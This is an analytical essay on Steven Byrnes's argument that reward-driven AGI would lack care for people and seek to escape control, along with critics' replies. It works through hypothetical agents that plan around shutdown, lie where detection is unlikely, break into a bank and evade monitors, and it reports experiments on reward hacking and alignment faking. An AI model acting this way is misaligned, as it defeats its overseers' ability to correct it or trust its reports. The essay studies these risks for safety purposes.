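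A small calculation shows how far cooperation can go without any concern. Imagine an AGI that runs a warehouse and deals every day with a haulage firm. Honest dealing earns it 3 points a day. It could cheat the firm once and earn 5, but the firm would then refuse its business and it would earn 1 point a day afterwards. With a discount of 0.9 a day, honesty is worth

3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + … = 30,

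while cheating is worth 5 + 9 = 14. The AGI deals honestly, and the firm's drivers might well think it a considerate partner.

Then the AGI acquires its own lorries and can earn 4 points a day without the firm. Cheating is now worth 5 + 36 = 41, and honesty is still worth 30. The AGI's attitude to the drivers hasn't changed, because their welfare was never part of either calculation.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) saw a similar pattern in trained agents. In their game Gathering, two players earned a reward for each apple they collected. Either could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game, but firing earned no reward in itself. The players mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce. In a second game, Wolfpack, every wolf close to a captured animal shared the reward, and the players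 learned to hunt together.

Neither game rewarded an agent for caring about the other, but the agents still cooperated where doing so earned them more reward. The researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, so greater capacity made them better at whatever the game rewarded. That fits Byrnes's view of cooperation for advantage. The agents were far too simple to test Barnett's idea about principles, since nobody taught them any and they had no reputation to keep.

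Barnett's argument may matter more for safety than for this premise. An AGI that behaved well because people could reward and punish it would keep behaving well for as long as they could, and laws might preserve that ability for a long time. Byrnes denies that this would make an AGI safe, because such an agent would turn on people as soon as that became worthwhile.

### Moral reasoning alone

A very intelligent machine might instead work out that people matter. Loosemore's version of this hope is an imagined AI that reads its own blueprint and leans towards giving itself compassion. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gives a better account of how reasoning changes people. A father who cares about his own children can see that other people's children matter just as much to their parents, and that his own have no special importance from an impartial point of view.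 If he accepts this argument, he may start sending money to help children abroad.

But the father already loves his children, and the argument extends that love. A machine that cares about nobody has nothing to extend except perhaps an interest in itself. It could follow the reasoning, and even agree that its own setbacks are no worse than anyone else's, and still choose the plan that raises the bank balance most. In an agent of Byrnes's kind, a conclusion affects action only if it changes how some plan scores, and a belief about ethics can't do that unless something in the agent gives it value. Curiosity could make the machine want to know what is right, but it might still have no desire to do it.

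Even when people seem to be moved by pure argument, they may be relying on social feelings, such as embarrassment at being caught in a double standard. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz argues that moral judgements involve emotions such as anger and disgust, and that empathy isn't necessary for these judgements and isn't what makes people act on them. If he is right, an AGI could have the empathy that Millidge describes and still lack the emotions people use to judge an act wrong.

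Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least slightly motivated to avoid it. They would say that the essay-writing machine doesn't really make moral judgements. That might be true, but developers would still need a way to make the machine judge sincerely, and giving it more intelligence or more philosophy to read might not do that.

In experiments, language models that reasoned longer were less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play games in which each player could keep points or put them into a shared pool. The pool grew and was divided equally, so the group did best if everyone gave, but each player did better by keeping its own points. Models that reason at length before answering gave less than models that don't. Asking an ordinary model to think step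 by step, or to reflect on its answer, also made it give less.

The points were worth nothing to the models, and a model that reasons may treat such a game as a puzzle with a correct, selfish answer. The ordinary models had also learned their generosity from human writing and from later training in how to behave. So the experiment can't show what a brain-like AGI would conclude about ethics. In these games, though, the models used the extra reasoning to work out which choice earned the most points.

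## How a task reward could produce alien motives and attempts to escape control

An AGI without social drives still needs rewards to learn from. Byrnes's fourth premise is that the rewards developers are likely to choose, such as profit, would make it indifferent to people and give it reasons to escape their control. The claims about indifference and escape need separate support.

### The bank-balance agent, step by step

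Suppose the owner of an online shop lets a learning agent run it and rewards the agent for every dollar added to her bank account. At first the agent has learned only how to set prices and order stock. She would approve of every plan it can generate, so the shop does well and she concludes that she chose a good reward.

As the agent learns more about business, it discovers that a loan raises the balance faster than sales do. The owner switches the agent off and rewrites the reward to subtract debts. Her new formula doesn't count deposits as debts, so the agent starts taking deposits for goods the shop can't supply, and the owner has to rewrite the formula again. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised January 2026), Byrnes calls this cycle of training, checking and correcting "the usual agent debugging loop". He thinks it explains how researchers have produced so many impressive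 results without a general way of getting the reward right.

The agent then learns enough about computers to think of the balance as a number in the bank's records. Breaking into the bank's website to change that number would earn it more than the shop could. It knows that this is theft and that its owner would be horrified, but neither fact lowers the plan's score unless it makes the plan more likely to fail.

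By this stage the agent also understands that its owner switches it off when she dislikes what it is doing. If it expects to add $1 million over the next year if left running, but sees a 30% chance that she will shut it down before it starts, that risk costs it $300,000 on average. A plan that removes the risk for less than that scores better than one that ignores it. Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. The owner can no longer rely on her corrections, because the agent now plans around them as it would any other obstacle.

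If Byrnes is right, developers can infer little about what an agent would do later from its good record as a shop manager. They will see better demonstrations and bigger profits until their agents start planning how to get around the developers. His forecast is also hard to check early, since he and an optimist would both expect a weak agent to behave fairly well.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

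The loan is an example of specification gaming, in which a reward function rewards behaviour its author didn't want. Real cases are common. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Byrnes also mentions a Tetris program that survived indefinitely by pausing the game, and an image classifier that inferred the labels from where they were stored on the hard drive.

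People often call this pattern Goodhart's law. A measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard enough to increase it. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory whose bonus depended on how many shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. He argues that developers can't stop a learning agent from looking for loopholes without losing what they value in it, because they want it to find solutions nobody else has thought of, and a loophole is one of those solutions.

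More carefully designed rewards can fail in the same way. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that the fitness agent Silver and Sutton proposed could earn more reward by attaching its user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward also depended on the user's feedback, a capable agent could threaten the user into giving good feedback.

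An AGI would presumably understand that nobody wants this, but Byrnes argues that an agent can understand its makers' intentions without adopting them. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander in which aliens say that they created humanity, that they meant people to eat their own children, and that they can correct the mistake. People would understand the offer and fight to avoid it. A developer could try to reward the AGI for adopting the developer's intentions, but would have to turn that idea into code. If the reward came from a button that the developer pressed when satisfied, the agent might just want somebody to press the button.

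One commenter on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) thinks that statisticians solved this problem decades ago. The commenter would score uncertain plans pessimistically, for example by subtracting five standard deviations from each plan's estimated value. If ordinary sales should bring in $50,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000, the plan scores $40,000. A novel plan expected to bring in $1 million with a standard deviation of $300,000 scores −$500,000, so the agent would investigate it cautiously before trying it. This might work if the agent were uncertain about what people want. But the bank-balance agent is rewarded only for raising the balance, and it could be quite sure that breaking into the bank would do that.

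### Values that depart from the reward

An agent trained with a good reward function could still come to want something other than what that function rewards, because its value function can be badly wrong in situations unlike those it was trained on. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it and on to the end. The agent could still jump over obstacles, but it had learned to value the wrong feature.

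Any history of rewards is compatible with many different value functions. An agent can also misjudge what caused a reward. A man punched by Tessa may flinch the next time he sees her, but if he mistook her for her identical twin, he will flinch at the twin instead. An AGI would be especially prone to such errors because people would want it to come up with new plans, and its value function would have the least evidence about those.

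Experience usually corrects these mistakes, but not always in time. If an agent has already copied itself to a computer outside the laboratory, or edited its own reward function, it is too late to teach it that the plan was bad.

Byrnes's clearest example of goal misgeneralization is people who refuse an addictive drug to protect their present values. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he says he has always avoided cigarettes for this reason. Most people would call that sensible, but to a programmer who had written the reward function, it would look as if the agent had foreseen how further training would change its values and avoided the training. The agent would then keep its values whether they were good or bad, and the programmer could not correct the bad ones.

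Goal misgeneralization makes an AGI's motives harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the AGI would be indifferent to people. A misgeneralized goal might happen to include some concern for customers. Byrnes expects further learning to gradually remove that concern unless the AGI acts in time to protect it.

### Fitting the reward too closely or too loosely

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two learning processes in a brain-like AGI. One updates the AGI's beliefs, as when a person hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires, shifting them towards whatever its reward function rewards.

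If the pull continues for long enough, the desires come to fit the reward function's flaws as well. In the extreme case, called wireheading, an agent takes control of its own reward signal and sets it to its maximum. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would rate this plan very highly. Byrnes points out that an agent predicts reward more accurately once it learns that wireheading yields high reward, although no developer would want it to learn this.

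Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this as a natural possibility because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. *Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes such an agent more likely. An AGI's training would probably be very varied, but a toy model can't show how much variety is enough. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on how likely this outcome is, because an agent that wanted to write a good scientific paper could also have reasons to escape.

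Developers could instead stop updating the agent's desires at some point. The agent would then keep whatever desires it had at the time, which might depend on accidents such as the order of its early experiences. It would also have to apply those desires to ideas it had never encountered. For example, an AGI that wants to do what its supervisor wants might at first think of her as having one consistent set of wishes. It might later learn enough psychology to see that her wishes conflict and change with her circumstances, but it would receive no further training about which of them count. Byrnes imagines another AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and finds that it values human lives no more than rocks.

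A moderate amount of training wouldn't necessarily help, since one agent could exploit a flaw in the reward in one part of its work and extend its frozen desires in a bizarre way in another. Timing is also difficult. Early in training, an AGI isn't capable enough to resist changes to its desires, but it has to learn to accept correction willingly by the time it can resist.

### What punishment teaches about lying

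Suppose developers try to teach an agent honesty by punishing lies. A lie about its work earns the agent 10 extra points and costs it 50 if someone catches it. If p is the probability of getting caught, the net value of the lie is

10 − 50p.

This is zero when p = 0.2, so lying starts to pay once the chance of detection falls below 20%.

| What the agent lies about | Chance of detection | Net value of the lie |
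|---|---|---|
| Whether it finished the task | 0.9 | −35 |
| How long the task took | 0.5 | −15 |
| Whether it checked its work | 0.1 | +5 |

If these situations come up equally often and the agent can't tell them apart, it loses 15 points on average by lying, so it learns not to lie at all. Once it can tell them apart, it learns to lie about checking its work. So the same punishments could make a simple agent honest and a more perceptive one selectively dishonest. Raising the penalty to 500 points lowers the threshold to 2%, but some lies may still be safe.

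Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. The rules "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" give exactly the same rewards, so the agent can't tell from training which one its developers intended. Honesty is the simpler rule, but Byrnes doubts that a learner would settle on it for that reason, because game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous unless they have turned blue.

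Developers might also set traps in which the agent seems able to break a rule unseen, and punish it when it tries. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later left the gates open and a bus was waiting outside, the prisoner would still escape. The punishments taught him which attempts were likely to fail, but they didn't make him want to be in prison.

The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about points and has tried some lies that went undetected. An agent that already disliked lying might never try it and so never learn that lying earns points, just as someone who refuses a drug never gets addicted. Byrnes replies that an agent can't learn to want to follow rules in the first place without sometimes breaking them. This is plausible for an agent that starts from nothing, but less convincing for one that has first learned from human examples.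 Still, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that today's language models often oversell their work and play down its problems.

### Behaviour-only rewards in general

Byrnes extends this argument to every behaviour-only reward, one that depends only on an agent's outward actions and their results. Examples include profits, game scores, passed tests and ratings of finished answers, and he says that almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviour-only. He calls them all "doomed" to lead eventually to AIs that act cooperatively while looking for a chance to escape control. He has more hope for rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking.

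The claim is about what an agent would want, so it could be true even of an AGI that never finds an opportunity to escape and always behaves well. Byrnes reasons that training tends to produce agents that score well, and that an agent could raise almost any score more easily if a copy of it were free to gather money and computers elsewhere. For example, an agent that wanted to write a great paper could then run many more experiments.

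An agent that is often rewarded for breaking the rules in minor ways, such as telling small undetected lies, might come to like the idea of large breaches. Byrnes compares it to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and sincerely says he would like to go to outer space, even though he will probably never go. But an agent that likes rounding up figures may never come to like fraud. People who round up figures usually don't, though Byrnes would credit their social drives for that.

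He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often misses the best strategy for earning reward. In *Self-dialogue*, the longer version he published five months earlier, he wrote that he had long been confused about whether such rewards would produce scheming.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that developers could use other AIs to monitor the agent, and that these monitors wouldn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent couldn't systematically exploit them. He also objected that Byrnes assumes the hostile AI has no weaknesses while the helpful ones have many. Byrnes revised his post to concede that AI assistants might stop an equally capable agent from drifting very far, but he still thinks the agent would learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid breaking rules.

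The lying calculation partly supports Shah. If monitors caught even a fifth of each kind of lie, no kind would benefit the agent on average. But they would have to catch that share of every kind the agent could think of, including kinds they had never seen before.

### Why different goals lead to similar plans

Byrnes thinks an AGI with strange motives would want to escape because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel.

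*The technical alignment problem* uses the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer. It would benefit from more money, influence, knowledge and ability, and from more copies of itself with the same goal. It would also have a reason to avoid being shut down or reprogrammed. When it sees a programmer open her laptop to change its goal, it predicts that letting her do so would make a cure less likely, and a plan that prevents the change scores higher. Yudkowsky and Soares also attribute the problem to indifference rather than malice.

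A simple count shows why an AGI might prefer to stay on under most goals. Suppose that switching it off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it bring about any of nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the outcome it likes best, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proved similar results for certain simplified environments. The article *Instrumental convergence* adds that the effect gets stronger as agents become more efficient. For example, two very powerful chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way.

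The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that preserve its desires, leave less to chance and give it more choices later. He doesn't find a similar tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and he concludes that the tendencies he does find support predictions of catastrophe only weakly at best.

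Gallow's result is a good reason not to predict much about an agent just because it has goals. It matters less for the bank-balance agent, because Byrnes doesn't pick that agent's goal at random. Money is part of what the agent wants, and its owner's ability to switch it off is an obvious threat to getting more. Gallow's result also doesn't undermine the prediction that agents will tend to preserve their desires, which is the tendency that would make an AGI hard to correct.

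### When the incentive is weaker

Instrumental convergence requires an agent that cares about the future and can plan flexibly for it. The incentive to acquire money or influence is strongest when the agent cares about results weeks, months or years away, because it then has time to benefit from them. For the agent to try to escape control, it must also expect more from escaping than from cooperating, after allowing for the chance of failure.

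An agent can care about what happens along the way, not only about future results. Consider a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then pays another cent to swap back, and keeps doing this all evening. He is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is getting what he wants.

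Preferences about how things are done can weaken the incentive to escape. *Reward Function Design* sketches an agent that scores each plan on the results it would achieve and on whether humans remain in control while it is carried out. Suppose the bank-balance agent averages the two scores. Running the shop under its owner's control scores 6 for money and 10 for control, an average of 8. Escaping scores 10 for money and 0 for control, an average of 5, so the agent stays. The control score has to cover the whole plan, because if it covered only the final outcome, the agent could take power and return it later.

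The balance can change as the agent becomes more capable. If escaping scored 40 for money and the other scores stayed the same, its average would rise to 20 and the agent would escape. Designers could prevent this by capping the money score, if they knew how to give an agent such preferences.

Byrnes leaves open whether such preferences would last. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers a failure in which an AGI's desires for results eventually override its desires to be honest and helpful. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) discusses an argument that an AGI with mixed motives would end up caring only about results after reflecting on itself, and one commenter says this comes closest to their own view. But Byrnes notes that humans have mixed motives and still developed language, science and a global economy. So an AGI could be very capable without caring only about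 results.

Humans also show that an agent can resist some changes to its values and accept others. Someone campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older, and call it growing wiser. Byrnes therefore describes the tendency to protect one's goals as a very strong default that other desires can override.

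A dislike of risk could weaken the incentive too. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes that AIs should value a reward w by a formula of the type

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where a larger a means more aversion to risk. Suppose an AGI can earn 100 points for certain by cooperating, or attempt an escape that brings 1,000 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If it just wants the most points on average, escaping pays once the chance of success passes 10%. With a set to 0.01, the chance has to pass about 63%. This would help only while success was in doubt, and a formula for what an AGI should want is not yet a way to make it want that. Byrnes draws this distinction in the same discussion, in reply to a different proposal.

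### Machines without an instinct for power

Jeff Hawkins, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reject the idea that intelligent machines would naturally try to take control. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins attributes greed and self-preservation to the older parts of the brain, which he doesn't plan to copy. Zador and LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They say humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for survival and status, and machines have no such history.

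They are right that a machine would have no urge to dominate unless its training produced one. Byrnes agrees with much of this, since he expects the first AGIs to lack most human drives, including the bad ones. But an agent can seek power without any such urge. A person might want to go on living because life is wonderful, or might be old, ill and tired but refuse to die before finishing a novel. Byrnes's argument requires only the second kind of self-preservation, which comes from having something left to do.

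In an online debate that followed the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person, disabling the person is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee. LeCun answered that no one able to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it that goal without safeguards. The disagreement had by then shifted from whether power-seeking requires a human instinct to whether designers would know how to write safeguards that work.

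Byrnes replies to Hawkins that a complete AGI needs a steering subsystem as well as a cortex, and *Two subsystems* argues that Hawkins's own book shows why. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values", but he later describes people's intelligent selves as trapped with "an ignorant brute", the old brain, which could spoil their hopes for a better future. If the neocortex has no goals, those hopes must also come from outside it. Byrnes thinks Hawkins places motives that people are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, in the cortex and leaves hunger and sex to the brainstem, when all of them start in the steering subsystem. LeCun's machine, with its module of fixed costs, would also have drives of some kind.

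### Shorter horizons and more modest goals

Shah also objected in the comments that developers reward an agent for what it does within a limited period, such as a day or a week. Training can therefore encourage a bid for power only if the bid raises the agent's reward before that period ends. If the shop's owner rewarded her agent each evening for the day's takings, a plan that took three months to increase takings would earn it no reward in training. Shah concluded that Byrnes should say these rewards might produce scheming, not that they are doomed to.

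Byrnes replied that people make plans that extend far beyond the time spans over which they have been rewarded. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan. A brain-like AGI could do the same, since it would judge a plan by whether the imagined results seemed good, however distant they were. The example shows that a brain can form long-term desires from short experience, but not that a machine trained on daily takings would do so. The boy's ambitions probably draw on social drives that the machine would lack. Another commenter expects the reward periods to get longer anyway, perhaps to a year or ten, because many of the most valuable tasks take that long.

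Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a broader criticism in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that alien motives are dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term results extremely hard, and adds that human-like motives with small flaws would be too. But he doesn't think developers need to build such an AI. He is most interested in AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe, and he finds strange motives in them less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

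Carlsmith argues that odd motives need not lead to attempts to escape. A machine could be strangely fixated on neat spreadsheets and still be harmless if it cared only about the spreadsheet in front of it. Byrnes's main reply is that an AGI with no long-term desires would achieve little, and that a less cautious company would soon overtake its makers by building one that had them. How far this is true probably depends on what work the AGI is meant to do. A firm that sold bookkeeping by the hour might never need an agent that cared about next year, but a firm that wanted its AGI to found and run companies probably would.

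## Whether imitating people supplies what innate drives would

Language models have no evolved drives, yet they usually treat people considerately. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, February 2026), a fictional optimist asks why artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, should be any different. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The optimist points out that almost no mind anyone has met, human or artificial, is like that.

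Byrnes agrees about today's language models, and in the comments he calls their risk of causing human extinction negligible. But he doesn't count their good behaviour as evidence about AGI, because his fifth premise is that AGI will get its abilities from reward-driven planning.

### Two ways to do something difficult

An AI that founded a company and ran it for years would have to choose thousands of actions that worked well together. It could hardly do that at random, so something has to explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

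Byrnes calls the first consequentialism. He means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, not that it follows the moral theory of the same name. The bank-balance agent works this way. He argues that such a search is ruthless by default, because it accepts any action that serves the goal. People plan this way too, but evolution also gave them social instincts.

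The second explanation is imitative learning. Developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do next, then have it do that. Since most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless, the system isn't either.

For a language model, predicting and acting are almost the same operation. If it predicts that the next word of a doctor's advice is "rest", it can print "rest". A brain can't turn a prediction into an action this directly. A girl who predicts her father's next word is predicting a sound, but to say the word she has to send commands to her larynx. Byrnes concludes that people never learn by imitation in this strict sense, so human kindness must have another source.

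Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about imitation. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. A chemist can copy down the result of an experiment, while a system that predicts her report has to work out the result. Training to predict people therefore need not produce a mind like theirs. Byrnes rejects this argument and credits imitation for language models' good behaviour.

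Byrnes's own pessimism comes from expecting ruthless AI whether or not language models get far beyond human knowledge, unless researchers have learned how to prevent it. If the models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and developers will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on consequentialism. If someone does get language models far beyond human knowledge, it will be by making them consequentialist. Byrnes expects the first case. He doesn't expect developers to stop at imitation, because he thinks AIs that could invent new sciences and industries would be worth a quadrillion dollars.

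The dilemma concerns superintelligence, but an AGI only has to do what capable people can do. A very good imitator might run a company without inventing any new science. Byrnes replies that anyone who can build an AI that does everything a clever adult can do over months and years is at most a year or two from superintelligence. For instance, a company with one artificial John von Neumann could run a million copies that work together at high speed. This seems right for an AI that matches people at everything, but companies could sell a lot of useful imitators that don't.

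### The sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain what he thinks imitators can't do. Someone puts millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world and leaves them there for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in 30,000 BC had much the same brains as people today, and they and their descendants invented writing, science and industry without any outside teacher. Byrnes thinks language models of the present kind could not make similar progress in the box.

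The models would need some way to keep their discoveries, such as writing notes and reading them before each new task. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because language models struggle with a large body of connected ideas that is missing from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. His example is linear algebra, in which matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and many other concepts depend on each other. He thinks clever people from a century before the subject existed would never invent it if each worked for one hour and left notes for the next, because nobody could absorb the earlier work in an hour, let alone add to it.

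The models could instead keep updating their weights, but they would need some way to select which new ideas to train on. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, they would sometimes train on their own mistakes, become more confident in them and build on them. Byrnes expects this to end in nonsense after enough rounds. The box therefore needs a reliable test of ideas, such as whether a plan worked. He argues that any such test amounts to an objective, and that training on it for long enough makes the models ruthless in pursuing it.

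Suppose each century in the box adds as much training as the models had received before the box was closed. What they learned from people would make up a tenth of their training after nine centuries and a hundredth after 99. Byrnes expects the niceness from human writing to be diluted in the same way. However, the influence of that writing might fall more slowly than its share of the training, because early training affects what a model learns from later training.

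The argument is weakest where it moves from testing ideas to changing motives. A chemist who drops a theory after a failed experiment doesn't care any less about her children. Byrnes accepts this for people, whose brains update beliefs and desires separately, but he thinks language models don't separate the two as clearly. One commenter noted that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes answered that people learn from surprise what the world is like, but not what to do in it.

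### Imitating discovery

A commenter argued that a perfect imitator of people would invent writing, since people did, so models that got stuck in the box would be bad imitators. On this view, getting stuck would reflect a flaw in today's models, and a better imitator might learn how people make discoveries without becoming ruthless.

Byrnes says language models capture deep and wide knowledge, and that they can imitate a person as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not well enough to repeat the process with a completely different subject. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand students of category theory would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented.

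He gives no experiment to support this, but researchers could train a model on detailed records of people learning many subjects, leave one subject out of all its training data, and test whether the model could master that subject over several simulated months. Steady progress would be evidence that imitating people can reproduce their ability to learn as well as their knowledge. For now, the claim is based mostly on the weaknesses of current models, which may not last.

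### Human-like goals and further training

Other commenters accept that AI will have to become more goal-directed. They hope it will start from the human-like goals it picked up by imitation and act like a good scientist, who pursues discoveries without wanting to hurt anyone. One puts the chance of getting "nice AIs" this way above 50% but is more nervous about superintelligence. The proposal relies on character training, in which developers describe the character they want and train the model to act that way.

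The commenter would continue character training as long as the model kept learning. If character training made up a tenth of every update in the sealed box, its share of all the training would approach a tenth and stay there. The model could also check new lessons against its existing values. People do something similar when they notice that a promotion they have worked for is damaging their marriage.

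Byrnes objects that character training depends on human writing. When people write that they are going to be honest, what they write next is usually honest, and a model has learned this pattern. If everyone who wrote those words had gone on to lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would produce a liar. The further a model moves from its original training, the less reason we have to expect the pattern to hold. Developers could use a separate AI judge that never changes, but Byrnes expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool it. If they kept each update small, he thinks the judge would eventually be too weak to pull the model back.

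This shows only that the method might fail. Regular character training could strengthen the link between honest words and honest acts before it weakened. The models in the box would also have to cooperate, so they would have some use for a language in which promises mean something. Both sides are arguing about a system that nobody has designed, which Byrnes says makes the disagreement hard to settle.

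### Which stage of training makes models considerate

Human writing includes the words of swindlers and bullies as well as kind people, and a model that has only been pretrained can imitate any of them. If the commenter who credits reinforcement learning with models' good behaviour is right, the model learns a considerate character by imitating people, and the post-training that follows selects that character.

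Byrnes's claim about the two stages is mainly about abilities, so he could accept that post-training selects the model's character, as long as that character was already there. But his explanation that models are decent because they imitate decent people would then be incomplete, since developers also have to reward decent behaviour.

This is not very encouraging for brain-like AGI. Rewarding pleasant answers works on a language model partly because the model already contains a helpful character that the reward can strengthen. A learner that started with random weights would have no such character, so the same reward might teach it to flatter. The dispute matters more if AGI comes from language models. In that case, more reinforcement learning would not necessarily make them less decent, because some of it would reward decency directly.

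### What reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes supports his view that abilities come mostly from pretraining by citing several 2025 papers that play down the role of reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues, for example, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models matched or beat them when both had many attempts.

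The arithmetic is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of producing the answer on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of producing it at least once in a hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning that raised the chance per attempt to 80% would make the model far more useful, but a patient user could already have got the answer from the original model.

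A commenter objected that reinforcement learning now takes up a growing share of training, so the older papers may soon be out of date. Byrnes replied that the share of computing is the wrong measure, since a training stage can use a great deal of computing and still leave most of a model's behaviour to pretraining. He said he would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI using only reinforcement learning, with no pretraining, and it wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model still wasn't psychopathic. He might be confused if models trained with reinforcement learning found solutions that the original models had only about a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, even with the cleverest sampling methods.

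The last test is less strict than it looks. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and the original model gets each one right 80% of the time, so its chance of getting them all right is about 10⁻⁹⁷. If training raised the figure for each step to 99.9%, the model would finish the project 37% of the time, through better reliability alone and without any new ideas. A sampling method that checked every step could also raise the original model's success rate this much, so the test's result depends on whether the steps can be checked separately.

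Some evidence from 2026 fits Byrnes's view. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Both models learned to cheat without being told how. In one set of tasks, both found a single trick that worked on every task, though the researchers had expected none to. But on unfamiliar tasks, the models tended to try their first idea and stop. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a toolkit of tricks, with only a light drive to use them. This was a small project, so it can't show what a company's much longer training would do.

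New mathematical results pose a bigger problem for Byrnes. When a language model proves a theorem nobody had proved before, it goes at least one step beyond its training data. If the ability came from imitation, imitation can go further than he suggests. If it came from reinforcement learning, which can reward any proof that a computer has checked, imitation matters less than he says. Either way, a model that could prove new theorems and still treat people well would be some evidence against his dilemma.

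It wouldn't refute him, because he asks for much more than one step. Proving an existing conjecture usually means combining concepts that mathematicians already have. Inventing linear algebra also meant thinking of the concepts and seeing that they were worth having. Models that created a new field and then built another on top of it, with no person choosing which results to keep, would come much closer to passing the sealed-box test.

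### Training models to cheat

If Byrnes is right about dilution, rewards for results should wear away the decency that a model learned from people. Researchers have tested a small version of this by rewarding language models for cheating, or "reward hacking". Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study in November 2025.

The Anthropic researchers first told models about some ways to cheat at programming tasks, either in the models' instructions or by training them on invented documents. They then gave the models reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where cheating in these ways earned full reward. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, where they sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with their training.

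Three measures prevented this. The researchers could stop the tricks from working, add safety training based on human ratings of varied situations, or use "inoculation prompting", which was the most reliable. In inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but the misbehaviour doesn't spread to other situations.

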